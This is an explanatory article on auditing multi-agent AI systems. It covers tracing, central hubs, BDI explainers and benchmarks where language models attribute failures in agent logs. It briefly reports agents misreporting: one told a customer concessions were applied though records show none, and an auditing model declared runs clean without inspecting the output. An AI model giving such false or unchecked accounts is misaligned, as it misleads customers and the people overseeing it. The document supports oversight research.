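# Central or distributed explanation in multi-agent systems: auditing, bottlenecks and shared protocols

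## What can be centralised when agents are explained?

An agent is a program that perceives something of its surroundings, decides what to do and acts with some independence. Some agents follow hand-written rules, and others follow a policy learned by trial and error. Many of the newest use a large language model to plan a step, carry it out with a tool, observe the result and plan again. A multi-agent system contains several agents whose actions affect one another or a shared outcome. The agents can be linked in many ways. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, mention structured calls between programs, messages in ordinary language and shared file systems. The agents may also have different owners. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, gives the example of a business's agent placing a purchase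 order with a supplier's agent.

Explaining a bad result from such a system requires records, which are stored data about what an agent received, did and sent. A log is a series of records, and a trace links the records of one task across all the agents that worked on it. An explanation answers a question about why something happened, or why something else did not, by citing causes or reasons. The explainer is whoever or whatever produces the explanation. In *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues allow it to be a person, an agent or a dedicated software component.

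A log can hold every message of a failed task without showing which message mattered, so a record alone is not an explanation. An explanation can also be fluent but wrong. This risk is clearest with a self-report, an agent's own statement of why it acted. Agents, like people, select the factors they cite, and Yan and colleagues warn that the selection may be inaccurate. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, judge an explanation useful if it is truthful and lets the receiver predict or infer more about the matter than the receiver's past observations alone would allow.

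In an audit, someone outside the operator's staff examines whether a system behaved as it should. Auditors need more than the operator chooses to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that develop the most advanced models, includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of auditing. In a multi-agent system, much of that information is in the agents' records, so what an auditor has to do depends largely on where those records are kept.

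### A pump that arrives two days late

In an invented example used throughout, a hospital runs two agents. A stock agent counts equipment, and a planning agent orders what the hospital will need. The stock agent reports an out-of-date count, so the planning agent orders a pump late. The planning agent also omits the deadline from the order. Because the order has no deadline, the supplier's agent chooses slow shipping. The carrier's agent delivers on schedule, but the pump arrives two days after the hospital needed it.

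No single agent's record shows the whole cause. The stock agent's log contains a count and a report of it. The planning agent's log contains the count it received and the order it sent, with no sign that the count was out of date. The supplier's log contains an order without a deadline and a reasonable choice of shipping. The carrier's log shows an on-time delivery, so the carrier's agent would correctly report no delay.

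Together, the four logs provide an explanation. The planning agent would have ordered sooner if it had had a current count, and the supplier's agent would have had a reason to pick faster shipping if the order had included a deadline. Whether either change alone would have saved the two days depends on the hospital's order date and the supplier's shipping options, so even this simple question requires information from both organisations.

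Both kinds of fault are common. Reid and colleagues describe errors that cascade because the next agent accepts a wrong output as valid input, as happened with the count. They also describe senders that leave out key information and receivers that fill the gap instead of asking. They cite an empirical study in which roughly one in three multi-agent system failures came from miscoordination between agents.

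Failure attribution is the task of identifying which agent, and which step, caused a failure. Reid and colleagues give three ways in which it goes wrong:

- The chain of records is incomplete or in fragments.
- The chain is complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify.
- No decisive step exists, because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions.

The late pump case involves each of these problems. Three organisations hold fragments of the chain, either of two steps by the hospital's own agents could have been the decisive one, and the supplier's and carrier's agents behaved reasonably throughout. Reid and colleagues think better record-keeping can address the fragmented chain and the hidden step. That seems more likely for the fragmented chain, because a fuller log also gives an investigator more to search when looking for the hidden step.

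Common ownership would not remove the difficulty. Even when one organisation governs every agent, the context and reasoning behind a task can be spread over several agents, "with no single record holding the whole picture", which Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor.

### Recording, explaining and answering

People who call an explanation system "centralised" may be referring to any of three jobs, and a designer can centralise or distribute each one separately. Recording means storing what each agent received, did and sent. Explaining means working out why the outcome occurred. Answering means taking a question and returning a reply the asker can use.

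Suppose the hospital, the supplier and the carrier all copy their agents' records to one service. That service is a central hub, which stores the records, works out why the pump was late and replies to the hospital manager. In distributed explanation, every agent keeps its own log and explains its own part. The manager must question four agents and combine their answers, unless the agents can pass the question among themselves. A mixed design centralises some of the work and distributes the rest. For instance, it might leave records and partial explanations with the agents and add a composer, a component that joins the partial explanations into one answer without storing all the records.

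Several published designs are partly central and partly distributed. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) attaches a logger to each agent and feeds the logs to one program that turns them into a narrative. (BDI agents choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.) *A Decentralized Explanatory System for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* has local explainers and a central composer named Spotlight. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff proposes giving each component a recorder and an explainer, with a single interface in front of them all.

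| Design | Recording | Explaining | Answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central hub | Hub stores everything | Hub | Hub |
| Yan and colleagues' narrative generator | A logger on each agent | One generator, from all the logs | One web interface |
| Spotlight | Knowledge stays local | Local explainers, then a central composer | One composed answer |
| Winikoff's architecture | One recorder per component | One explainer per component | One interface |
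| Fully distributed | Each agent | Each agent | Each agent |

Each of the three jobs can be done in either of two places, which gives eight combinations, and a job can also be divided, as Spotlight divides explaining. The table lists the designs people have thought of, not which ones work best. Winikoff's architecture is a proposal, Spotlight has a proof of concept with a qualitative evaluation, and the narrative generator so far explains individual agents but not their interactions.

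All three mixed designs centralise answering because users expect one coherent account of the whole system, even where many agents run it. This single interface can mislead an auditor, though, because it makes the system look centralised when anyone checking an answer against the evidence still has to visit every recorder.

### Central explanation without central control

Much of the literature on centralised and decentralised agents concerns who decides what the agents do, rather than how they are explained. *Beyond Frameworks* (2025) studies collaboration among agents. In its centralised arrangement, an instructor agent selects who speaks, directs the exchanges and curates the discussion history. In its decentralised arrangement, the agents decide when and how to take part, under rules they all accept, and often settle questions by vote. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*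 (2026) treats central and decentralised coordination as the endpoints of one space, with intermediate systems between them. Control can therefore be centralised to different degrees, and the degree does not determine where a system's explanations come from.

The pump's four agents have no common controller, and the hospital cannot instruct the carrier's agent. A hub could still explain what all four did together if it had their records. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gives some experimental support for explaining independent agents jointly. Its agents follow decentralised policies learned from reward. Participants read an explanation of a search-and-rescue scenario with four agents and four tasks, then answered "When", "Why Not" and "What" questions that tested their predictions. They answered significantly more questions correctly with explanations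 that covered how the agents' tasks depended on one another than with a baseline that covered only each agent's own behaviour. The scenario was small, and predicting what agents will do is easier to score than finding out why a real delivery failed. The result supports explanations that cover the agents together, but it does not show whether one central component has to write them.

The reverse is also possible. A single dispatcher could direct a fleet of delivery robots while each robot keeps its own sensor log. Anyone who wanted to know why one robot stopped would have to check that robot's log.

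Control and explanation do affect each other. *InconLens* (2026) points out that when a central orchestrator divides up a task, assigns the parts and monitors progress, its messages already form a compact summary of how the task went. A hub in such a system therefore starts with much of its trace. But an orchestrator has only the information that the other agents pass to it. If the hospital's planning agent had been the orchestrator, its messages would have repeated the stale count as a fact.

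### Who asks, and what they need

A design that works well for one person seeking an explanation may work badly for another. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) adopts an argument from human-centred research that who needs an explanation, and why, is as critical as the technical mechanism.

The nurse waiting for the pump is a user, and wants a short reason and to know whether the delay is likely to happen again. Woodgate and colleagues distinguish between people who apply a system's decisions, who want reasons to be confident in them, and people affected by those decisions, who want to know whether the system treated them fairly and what would have changed the result. Kraus, in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, reports an experiment with 208 people on decisions that affect several parties, such as seating plans and vehicle routes. Substantive explanations, whether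 short or detailed, raised satisfaction and reduced complaints. A placebo explanation, that the algorithm had simply produced the result, made no difference. Kraus also warns that fully explaining such a decision may compromise privacy by revealing what other people wanted. Satisfaction is a fair measure of an explanation for users, but it is of little use to an auditor because a false explanation can also satisfy people.

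Developers want to find the faulty step and repair it. The framework from Yan and colleagues describes events to them in programming-language terms, as messages received, beliefs updated and plans selected. Designers get a higher-level account of the same events, in which a new goal leads to an intention and the intention leads to an action. A further level for end users, in the vocabulary of the domain, is still future work.

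An auditor has to establish whether the system met its obligations and who is responsible if it did not. The auditor must also be able to check the explanation against evidence other than the explainer's own account, and may need information well beyond the agents' behaviour. Winikoff contrasts an engineer debugging a system with a lawyer building a liability case. The lawyer may also need to know how the developers built the system, what they did to reduce risk, how often it fails and what explanations it gave to users at the time.

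Another agent may also ask for an explanation. In *Let's Talk This Out* (2026), a component evaluates its own model to see whether a goal holds. In a worked example, the model yields 4.76 but the goal requires 6. The component then computes a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to be different for the goal to hold, and sends it to another component. An agent can use an explanation in numbers or formal notation that would be useless to the nurse, and can act on it while the task is still running. If the supplier's agent had told the planning agent that it was choosing slow shipping because the order had no deadline, the hospital might have had its pump on time.

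### The trade-off

A hub should be the easier design for the auditor of the late pump. There is one store to search and one format to learn, and the four agents' records are already together, so nobody has to request them from three organisations. But because every agent sends its records to the hub, it may become a bottleneck. It may also be a single point of failure, whose loss would make the whole system's explanations unavailable. *Beyond Frameworks* raises both worries about an instructor agent, which has a controlling role, so they apply differently to a hub that only explains. If that hub stops, the pump still ships but nobody can say afterwards why it was late, whereas losing a controlling hub may stop the work itself.

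A distributed design has no hub to overload or lose, and each organisation keeps its own records. But it needs an explanation protocol, which is a set of agreed rules for how agents request, phrase, link and return explanations. The supplier's account must refer to the same order as the hospital's, and "on schedule" in the carrier's account must link back to the supplier's choice of slow shipping. Without such links, four truthful partial accounts may fail to explain the delay because, as *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues, the behaviour of a whole system does not reduce to the sum of explanations of its components. The choice therefore depends on whether a hub makes audits as much easier as expected when there are long logs and many agents, and on whether separate organisations can agree on a protocol good enough to make a hub unnecessary.

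## How does a central hub record and explain agents?

Most central recording uses a method that is older than today's agents. A single web search at Google could involve thousands of machines and many services built by different teams, and an engineer who saw a slow result often could not tell which service was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to deal with this. Dapper gave each request an identifier, attached it to every piece of work done for that request, and gathered the records in a central store. Engineers call this method distributed tracing, even though the records of the distributed work usually end up in one place.

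### From an agent's action to a stored trace

An operator first has to instrument each agent, which means adding code that records each time the agent receives, does or sends something. Google's engineers put this code into the few libraries that nearly all its programs already used to communicate and schedule work, because they thought tracing would be fragile if it depended on every programmer's cooperation. Of thousands of applications, 73 still needed some manual work. The hospital, the supplier and the carrier in the pump example share no such libraries, so each would have to instrument its own agent.

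When a task begins, the first agent generates a trace ID for it. Every later agent must use the same ID, so it has to be passed along with the work. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, puts it in a header, a short line of data attached to each web request. The header contains a version number, a 32-character trace ID, a 16-character ID for the sender's current operation, and a set of flags. An agent that receives the header keeps the trace ID, replaces the operation ID with one for its own operation, and attaches the updated header to the requests it sends next. The header must not contain personal data, since its only purpose is to let someone match records later. Other protocols are adopting the format. IETF's *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2026), a draft internet standard, applies it to network configuration.

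A span is the record of one operation. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation of an open-source tracing toolkit, a span has a name, start and end times, the trace ID, its own ID and its parent's ID. The parent is the operation that requested this one or contains it. A span without a parent is the root, where the task began. Developers can add attributes, which are named values such as an order's deadline, and events, which are notes with a timestamp. A program can use the parent IDs to rebuild the whole tree of operations, even if the spans came from different machines.

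In Dapper, each machine writes its spans to a local file, and a background program sends them to a central database, where each trace fills one row and each of its spans fills one column. The median delay in collecting the data was under 15 seconds. About a quarter of the time, however, the slowest 2 per cent of the data could take many hours, so someone who queries a hub straight after a failure may mistake a late record for a missing one. Users can retrieve a trace by its ID or search by service, machine and time.

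An auditor's hub would have to keep more than Dapper did, because Google built Dapper mainly to find slow services. Dapper's first production version kept about one trace in 1,024. That was enough for Google's busiest services, where any important pattern recurs thousands of times, but an auditor who asks about one late pump needs the trace of that pump. Dapper also left out message contents for privacy, unless a developer chose to add them. Without contents, the trace of the pump order would show that the planning agent sent an order, but not whether the order gave a deadline.

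### The pump order as a trace

Suppose that all four agents report to one hub and that they record the contents that matter. With some invented dates, the trace looks like this:

```
1  Planning agent: provide a pump by 12 March        3-14 March
   2  Stock agent: report spare pumps                3 March
         result: 3 spare
         link: stocktake of 24 February (another trace)
   3  Planning agent: schedule the order             3 March
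         result: order on 9 March
   4  Planning agent: place the order                9 March
         deadline: none
      5  Supplier's agent: choose shipping           9 March
            result: standard, 5 days
         6  Carrier's agent: deliver the pump        9-14 March
               due 14 March, delivered 14 March
```

An auditor starts at span 6, which shows that the carrier's agent delivered on the day it had promised, so the delay arose earlier. The parent, span 5, records the choice of five-day shipping, and its parent, span 4, records an order with no deadline. The root, three steps up from span 6, contains the date the hospital needed the pump. The planning agent had that date but left it out of the order.

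The stale count takes more work to trace, because spans 2, 3 and 4 are all children of the root and no parent ID connects the order to the count. A parent ID identifies the operation that requested or contained another one, not the information a decision relied on. The auditor has to open span 3, notice that the planning agent put off the order on the same day it received a count of three spare pumps, and infer the connection.

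The count came from a routine stocktake, a separate task with its own trace. OpenTelemetry can connect the two traces with span links, which are optional pointers between spans in different traces. The auditor follows the link from span 2 and learns that the count was seven days old when the stock agent reported it. An old count can still be right, so the auditor needs another record to show that this one was wrong, such as a record that three pumps left the storeroom on 27 February. The hub has that record only if the storeroom's system also reports to it.

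If the planning agent had ordered on 3 March, the same five-day shipping would have delivered the pump on 8 March, saving the two days. Span 5 doesn't show whether a deadline alone would have been enough, because it records only the shipping option that the supplier's agent chose. An operator who wants to use a hub to answer "why not" questions should therefore have agents record the options they rejected.

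A search for errors would have found none of this, because all six operations finished without one. OpenTelemetry gives every span a status, and the default value means that the operation finished without an error.

Now suppose that the supplier's agent generates a new trace ID instead of keeping the one it received. The hub still has all six spans, but it stores them as two traces:

```
Trace A
1  Planning agent: provide a pump by 12 March
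   2  Stock agent: report spare pumps
   3  Planning agent: schedule the order
   4  Planning agent: place the order

Trace B
5  Supplier's agent: choose shipping
   6  Carrier's agent: deliver the pump
```

An auditor who starts from the late delivery can now trace it back only to span 5, which looks like the beginning of the task, and may conclude that the supplier caused the delay by choosing slow shipping. Someone at the hospital who starts from the order finds no sign of what happened to it. Each trace looks complete on its own, so the break is easy to miss.

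Under the W3C standard, an agent starts a new trace if it receives no header or one it cannot read. A company may also restart a trace on purpose so that outsiders cannot match up its requests, although the standard asks companies to keep such restarts to a minimum. A restart does the most harm to the explanation where the hospital's order crosses from one company to another.

The supplier's agent could repair the break by recording a span link back to the order. Without that link, the auditor could match the two traces by order number, if both contain one. Some tracing systems use no identifiers and infer statistically which messages belong together, but Sigelman and colleagues note that these need more data to be accurate, and a single pump order provides very little.

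### Turning records into explanations

With Dapper, an engineer had to read the trace and work out what had gone wrong. Yan and colleagues' narrative generator for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents automates part of that work. A belief is something the agent takes to be true about its surroundings, a desire is something it would like to bring about, and an intention is a course of action it has committed to. A desire that the agent has decided to pursue is called a goal. Because a BDI agent's program handles these items explicitly, a logger can record each change to them as it happens. The prototype works with agents written in Jason, a BDI programming language. Its logger extends the program that runs the agents, so developers don't have to add logging statements themselves.

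Yan and colleagues call their accounts for developers, designers and users the implementation, design and domain levels, and they define each level *i* by three things:

- *Eᵢ* is the set of event types that can occur in an account at that level.
- *bᵢ* is a mapping function. For an event *e*, *bᵢ(e)* is the set of events one level down from which the generator derived *e*.
- *ρᵢ* is an explanation function. For an event *e*, *ρᵢ(e)* is the set of events at the same level that explain *e*.

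A narrative is the sequence of events at one level, written out as sentences. The generator builds the implementation level directly from the log and derives the design level from that. For example, when an agent receives a message and then adds a belief, the two events become a single "new belief" event at the design level, with the name of the agent that sent the message. Applied to the planning agent on 3 March, the three levels might give these accounts:

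| Level | Reader | Account of why the order waited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implementation | Developer | Message from stock agent: spare(pump, 3). Belief spare(pump, 3) added. Goal provide(pump) created. Plan order_later selected; its condition is that at least one pump is spare. |
| Design | Designer | New belief from stock agent: three spare pumps. New goal: provide a pump. New intention for that goal, using the plan "order later". |
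| Domain | Hospital staff | The planning agent put off the order because three pumps were reported as spare. |

The prototype cannot yet produce the domain-level account, because someone would first have to specify which hospital events matter and which events cause others.

An explanation in this framework is a selection from the narrative. When a designer asks why the agent acted, *ρ₁* returns the intention behind the action, and a further question returns the goal behind the intention. The chain stops there because no events explain new goals or new beliefs. If the auditor asked why the planning agent ordered on 9 March, the answer would be that it intended to order later so that it could provide a pump. That answer would omit the count of three spare pumps, which is in the narrative a few lines above. An auditor would need a fuller function that also cites the beliefs behind a choice,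 which the framework allows.

A test by Yan and colleagues is similar to the case of the stale count. In their example system, a household robot fetches beer and orders more from a supermarket's agent when the fridge is empty. They removed the line of code that updates the robot's belief after a delivery, and the robot ordered more beer when the supermarket had just delivered some. The ordinary console output showed the second delivery but not the reason for it. The narrative included the robot's selected plan, which required that no beer was available, so a developer could work out that the belief was out of date. The developer still had to notice that the update was missing, and the prototype cannot answer questions about why an agent did not do something. Yan and colleagues planted the fault themselves and have not yet tested the tool with users.

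They also require explanations at different levels to agree. If a goal explains an action at the design level, the log events behind the goal must be part of the explanation of the log events behind the action. The rule is meant to stop a designer and a developer from getting conflicting answers. The prototype does not fully satisfy it, because its implementation-level function returns only goals, whereas at the design level an intention explains an action. Even a version that satisfied the rule would only guarantee that the accounts agree with one another, so all of them would include the count of three pumps.

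One logger holds the histories of all the agents, but a user has to match their narratives by hand to see how one agent influenced another. Trace IDs could partly automate this. The planning agent's narrative ends at a belief that came from the stock agent, and a span ID stored with that belief would let an auditor find the operation in which the stock agent sent it. The auditor could then use narratives to see what happened inside each agent and spans to follow the connections between them. No published tool in this group combines narratives and spans.

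*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a more thorough form of centralisation. All information in the robot passes through a Central Executive, which consists of one BDI agent that makes the high-level decisions and one explainer that stores what it needs to explain them. To avoid a bottleneck, other components may communicate directly as long as the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time.

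Their worked example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. On its way from waypoint A to B, the rover detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. An operator asks why. The explainer has the sensor reading, the belief the agent formed from it and the change of plan, so it can answer that there was an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It could also attach an image of the obstacle so the operator could check whether the belief was true.

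The architecture is also meant to answer questions about actions the rover has not taken. An inspector might ask why it can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum of waste. The explainer passes the instruction to the agent as a dry run. The agent tries to select a plan, fails, and returns the condition that prevented it. The explainer then turns this into an answer. An inspector could test safety rules one by one this way before anyone puts the software on a real robot. The dry run requires changes to the agent's reasoning program, so a hub that only receives copies of records cannot offer it. In the pump case, the hub would need permission to run the supplier's agent with a deadline added to the order, and would need the shipping options of 9 March to get a meaningful result.

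Luckcuck and colleagues had not implemented the architecture, and it describes the components of one robot rather than several agents with different owners. It also centralises control along with explanation, which would not work for the pump's four agents. But it uses a BDI agent, so mathematical tools can check the agent's program before it runs, an advantage that tracing lacks. One property they mention is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. This property concerns only the agent's belief, so an agent with a faulty sensor could satisfy it in the wrong place.

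Agents built on language models have no list of beliefs for a logger to read, so a common substitute is to have each agent write out its own reasons. Microsoft's *Implement transparency and explainability*, a training unit for developers, gives the example of an invented company that runs several agents to review code. Each finding comes with the agent's name, version, role and confidence, and a reasoning trace that contains the lines of code examined, the pattern they matched and the steps to the conclusion. An orchestrator groups the findings by place in the code, keeps each agent's name attached and is supposed to point out disagreements. A reviewer can look up the quoted lines to check whether the flaw exists, but this does not show whether the agent followed the steps it wrote down, because the reasoning trace is a self-report.

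### What becomes easier for an auditor

A central hub lets an auditor search all the agents' records with a single query. Microsoft's example is a query for all security findings for one customer in one quarter that a human reviewer overruled. An auditor at the hospital could search for every late delivery whose order had no deadline, and learn whether the pump was an isolated case. But the query can only return what the agents reported. If the stock agent had labelled its old count with the current date, the hub would have returned that false date.

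Records in one format are easier to read and to put in order. An auditor can place the actions of all four agents on one timeline without first finding out how each company writes its dates. The clocks of different machines may disagree, but Dapper's tools limit the error by using the fact that a request must be sent before it is received. The agents also have to use the same names for the same things, and OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for this. A record can follow the format and the conventions and still be false, for example if it lists three spare pumps when there are none. A common format can even lose evidence if it has a field for the count but none for the date of the stocktake.

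A single retention rule keeps all parts of a trace for the same length of time. If the carrier deleted its records after a month and the hospital kept its own for years, an auditor who arrived in May would find a record of the order but not of the delivery. In Microsoft's example, the retention period depends on the customer's contract and is typically seven years for financial firms. Dapper's users, who were mostly looking for recent faults, wanted at least two weeks. The rule has to cover more than messages. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *X-SYS*, a design for systems that explain single models, point out that an auditor may need to reconstruct which model, data and configuration produced an explanation. If the hospital updates its planning agent in April, the new version is poor evidence of why the old one postponed an order in March, and any explanation kept from March could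 still be mistaken.

A hub also lets an auditor compare agents' records. If the order that the planning agent sent differs from the order that the supplier's agent received, either something altered the message or one of the records is wrong. Agreement can be weak evidence that the records are right. The stock agent and the planning agent both have records of three spare pumps, but the planning agent got the number from the stock agent, so the second record confirms only that the message arrived. The sample code in Microsoft's unit makes a related mistake. When more than one agent reports a finding about the same lines, the code adds a note that the agents "independently identified concerns" and that confidence is therefore higher, without checking whether the agents worked independently or found the same problem. In the unit's own illustration, one agent finds a security hole and the other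 finds poor error handling.

Finally, an auditor can check a hub for missing records. A gap is suggested by a span whose parent is not in the store, or a request for which no receiving agent has a span. This check works only when neighbouring records point to the missing one. Sigelman and colleagues could not say exactly what share of Google's programs supported tracing, because Dapper does not detect programs that produce no trace information. The W3C standard also allows a service to pass the header on unchanged without recording anything, which is even harder to detect. If the supplier's agent did that, the carrier's delivery would appear directly beneath the hospital's order, with no visible gap and no record of the choice of slow shipping. To catch this, the auditor needs a list of the agents that should have taken part, from a source other than the hub. Even a trace that includes every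 agent may not show the cause. A request can be slow because others were ahead of it in a queue, as happened at Google, and the reason is then in the traces of those other requests.

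## How accurate are explanations drawn from a full log?

Even when every agent has kept the trace ID and the hub holds every record and message in full, an auditor still has to work out why the task failed. When logs are long, auditors often give that job to a language model, and researchers have begun to measure how often such a model identifies the cause correctly.

### Finding the decisive error

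*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turned failure attribution into a scored task. For a run τ, *Z(τ)* is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. If agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*, τ′ is the run with that mistake corrected, the earlier steps unchanged, and the later steps changed to follow correctly from the correction. The mistake is a decisive error if correcting it turns failure into success, so that *Z(τ)* = 1 and *Z(τ′)* = 0. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

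In the pump example, a current count would have brought the order forward enough to save the two days, so the stock agent's report is a decisive error. The missing deadline may be another. But the report came first, so it is the only correct answer under this rule, and a method that named the missing deadline would score nothing. The hospital might still learn more from hearing about the missing deadline, since a deadline on every order would also protect it against other causes of delay.

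Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents in a dataset called Who&When. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question that required research or tools. People designed the other one, Magentic-One, as a general assistant with five agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels until they discussed them. They read the logs and checked the websites the agents had visited, so each label is a judgement about what a correction would have done.

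The researchers then had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, read each log all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly judging which half contained the mistake. The figures below are averages over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
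| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |

No method was best at naming both the agent and the step. The best result for steps was less than three percentage points above guessing, and reading the whole log at once did worse than guessing. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times in a run, so a prediction can pick the wrong step and still get the agent right. This is partly why naming the agent is easier. An auditor who knows only the agent can tell which company to question but not which step to ask about.

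Accuracy fell as logs got longer. Magentic-One's logs ran from 5 to 130 steps, and on the longest ones all three methods identified the exact step close to 0 per cent of the time. This is a problem for a central hub, whose main advantage is having everything in one place. Narrowing the search helped a little. When GPT-4o first named an agent from the whole log and then examined only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3 per cent of Magentic-One's failures, compared with 7.9 per cent for the step-by-step method alone. The combination processed nearly nine times as much text as a single reading of the log.

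These methods are more useful to an auditor who can accept a less exact answer. Reading the whole log at once located the error to within five steps in 43 per cent of Magentic-One's failures. All three methods also correctly identified which of its agents made decisive errors most often, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. A hospital could therefore trust an answer about which agent most often delays its orders more than an answer about one pump.

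### What has improved since

Newer methods do better on the same dataset. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how an error spreads from one step to later ones. It reports that this method had the highest step accuracy of those compared, on both kinds of system, and did relatively well even on long logs. With every method, step accuracy was still markedly lower than agent accuracy. The evidence on long logs is limited because the study divides 58 Magentic-One runs into six groups by length. With only 9 to 11 runs in each group, a single run can change a group's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

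Finding the faulty step may not require a language model. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores the steps with a smaller program that generates no text. It outperformed methods based on language models at finding the faulty step, and took 79 per cent less time than the fastest of them. This speed would matter for a hub that had to check every failed task instead of only the few that someone complained about.

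These results are hard to compare with those from other datasets because researchers obtain failures in different ways. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses 1,423 real runs, of which 885 failed, and people verified the first mistake in each failure. *CatchBench* (2026) describes another dataset, with 12,326 runs into which researchers inserted errors. The location of an inserted error is known exactly, but the error may not resemble those that agents make on their own. Labels for natural failures are less certain. The first mistake in a run also may not be decisive, since the agents may recover from it.

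Small differences between methods deserve little weight. In *CatchBench*'s test of finding errors, 126 runs were not enough to separate the top-scoring model from seven others.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects to scoring that assumes a failure has one correct cause. It instead compares a model's answers with the views of several human annotators. When the researchers sampled a model repeatedly, its answers covered those views well, in contrast to the near-random results on Who&When. The pump example supports the objection, because one reasonable investigator could blame the count and another the deadline. But the task is easier when several answers are acceptable, so some of the improvement comes from the change in scoring. An auditor assigning liability would also still need to choose between the answers.

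### Citations an auditor can look up

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) report an apparently far better result in *EAIR*. They built five simulated office workflows in which agents can break a rule together even though each behaves acceptably on its own. In one workflow, customer-service agents can give a customer small credits, up to a shared limit of $40 a quarter. In one run, four agents each acted within their own powers but together credited the same customer $54.99.

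Ma and colleagues tested an auditing agent on 100 runs it had not seen. The failure that the workflow was built to expose occurred in 44 of them. The researchers call these failures "seeded", although they set up the conditions for failure but did not insert a faulty step. The auditing agent received the messages, tool calls and results, as well as the organisation's policies, permissions and documents, including documents the working agents had never opened. It received no labels that would reveal the failure.

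The auditing agent had to report each finding in a fixed format that named the point between agents where things went wrong, the path the problem took, the rule broken, the steps that supported the finding, and a repair. A program then checked that every cited step existed, that the stated connection between agents matched the record, and that every quotation was word for word.

The auditing agent identified all 44 failures, and 80 of its 81 findings passed the citation check. When the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, audited the runs with a short prompt that let it answer in free text, only 42 of its 87 findings had citations that fully resolved. The free-text reports also flagged all 44 failures, although software recognised only 43 because one report had an unusual heading. The full procedure therefore made findings easier to check but did not catch more of the 44 failures.

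The auditing agent recognised a failure in all 44 runs, but its task was easier than the one in Who&When, which remains unsolved. The agent only had to recognise that a run contained a failure, whereas Who&When requires finding the one step that caused it. The agent also had the organisation's written rules, and adding up four payments and comparing the total with a limit is easier than judging where a long web search first went wrong. It did tend to look in the right places, since in 43 of the 44 runs every finding cited at least one step that the researchers had marked as important.

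The auditing agent also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without the target failure, so 77 of the 100 runs had at least one finding. Ma and colleagues think many of these are real problems of other kinds. They checked four against the records and agreed with each. In one, an agent told a customer that a rate lock and other concessions were in place, but the record didn't show that anyone had applied them. A second language model judged that all 37 findings from these runs were supported. That is encouraging, but a person with limited time would need to know which of the 77 runs to read first.

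The choice of model also mattered. With the same instructions, Grok 4.20 Reasoning identified only 18 of the 44 failures, even though 97 of its 100 reports had the correct format. According to its logs, it missed failures because it started to inspect a run and then declared it clean without waiting for the output, so a correctly formatted report does not establish that the auditor looked at the evidence.

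### Why a correct citation does not prove a cause

Suppose a finding is that the pump was late because the supplier's agent chose standard shipping, and it cites span 5, correctly quoting "standard, 5 days". The citation would pass the program's check, but the finding leaves out the old count and the missing deadline. The check establishes only that an event happened, not that it caused the outcome, so Ma and colleagues separately assess whether the cited steps support the finding.

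A cause can also be something that did not happen. The customer received too much because nothing added up the payments across agents, and no step in a log records a missing check. The auditing agent can cite the four payments, but it has to infer that the check was missing from the policy and the other steps.

The same caution applies to a further test on 100 logs from seven other agent frameworks. All 29 findings had citations that resolved, but the researchers did not compare the findings with known failures. The test therefore shows that the report format works on unfamiliar logs, but not how many findings were right.

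Ma and colleagues came closer to testing causes when they repaired the workflows. For the customer credits, they had an agent add a check of the running total at the point of payment, and none of 20 new runs exceeded the limit. Across all five workflows, the target failure happened in 3 of 100 new runs. The new runs all used one model, whereas the main experiments used ten, so some of the improvement may come from the model. A successful repair also doesn't always identify the original cause. For example, sending every hospital order by courier would have got the pump there in time whatever was wrong with the count.

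### Scores for features, or a reading of the trace

Many established explanation methods, such as feature attribution, do not use a trace. Feature attribution scores each input to a model by its contribution to one output. If a program sorts job advertisements into IT jobs and others, for instance, the word "software" may get a high score for pushing an advertisement towards IT. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared feature attribution with reading traces. On job advertisements, feature attribution was fairly stable. When the researchers slightly altered the inputs to a simple classifier, the ranking of words stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order.

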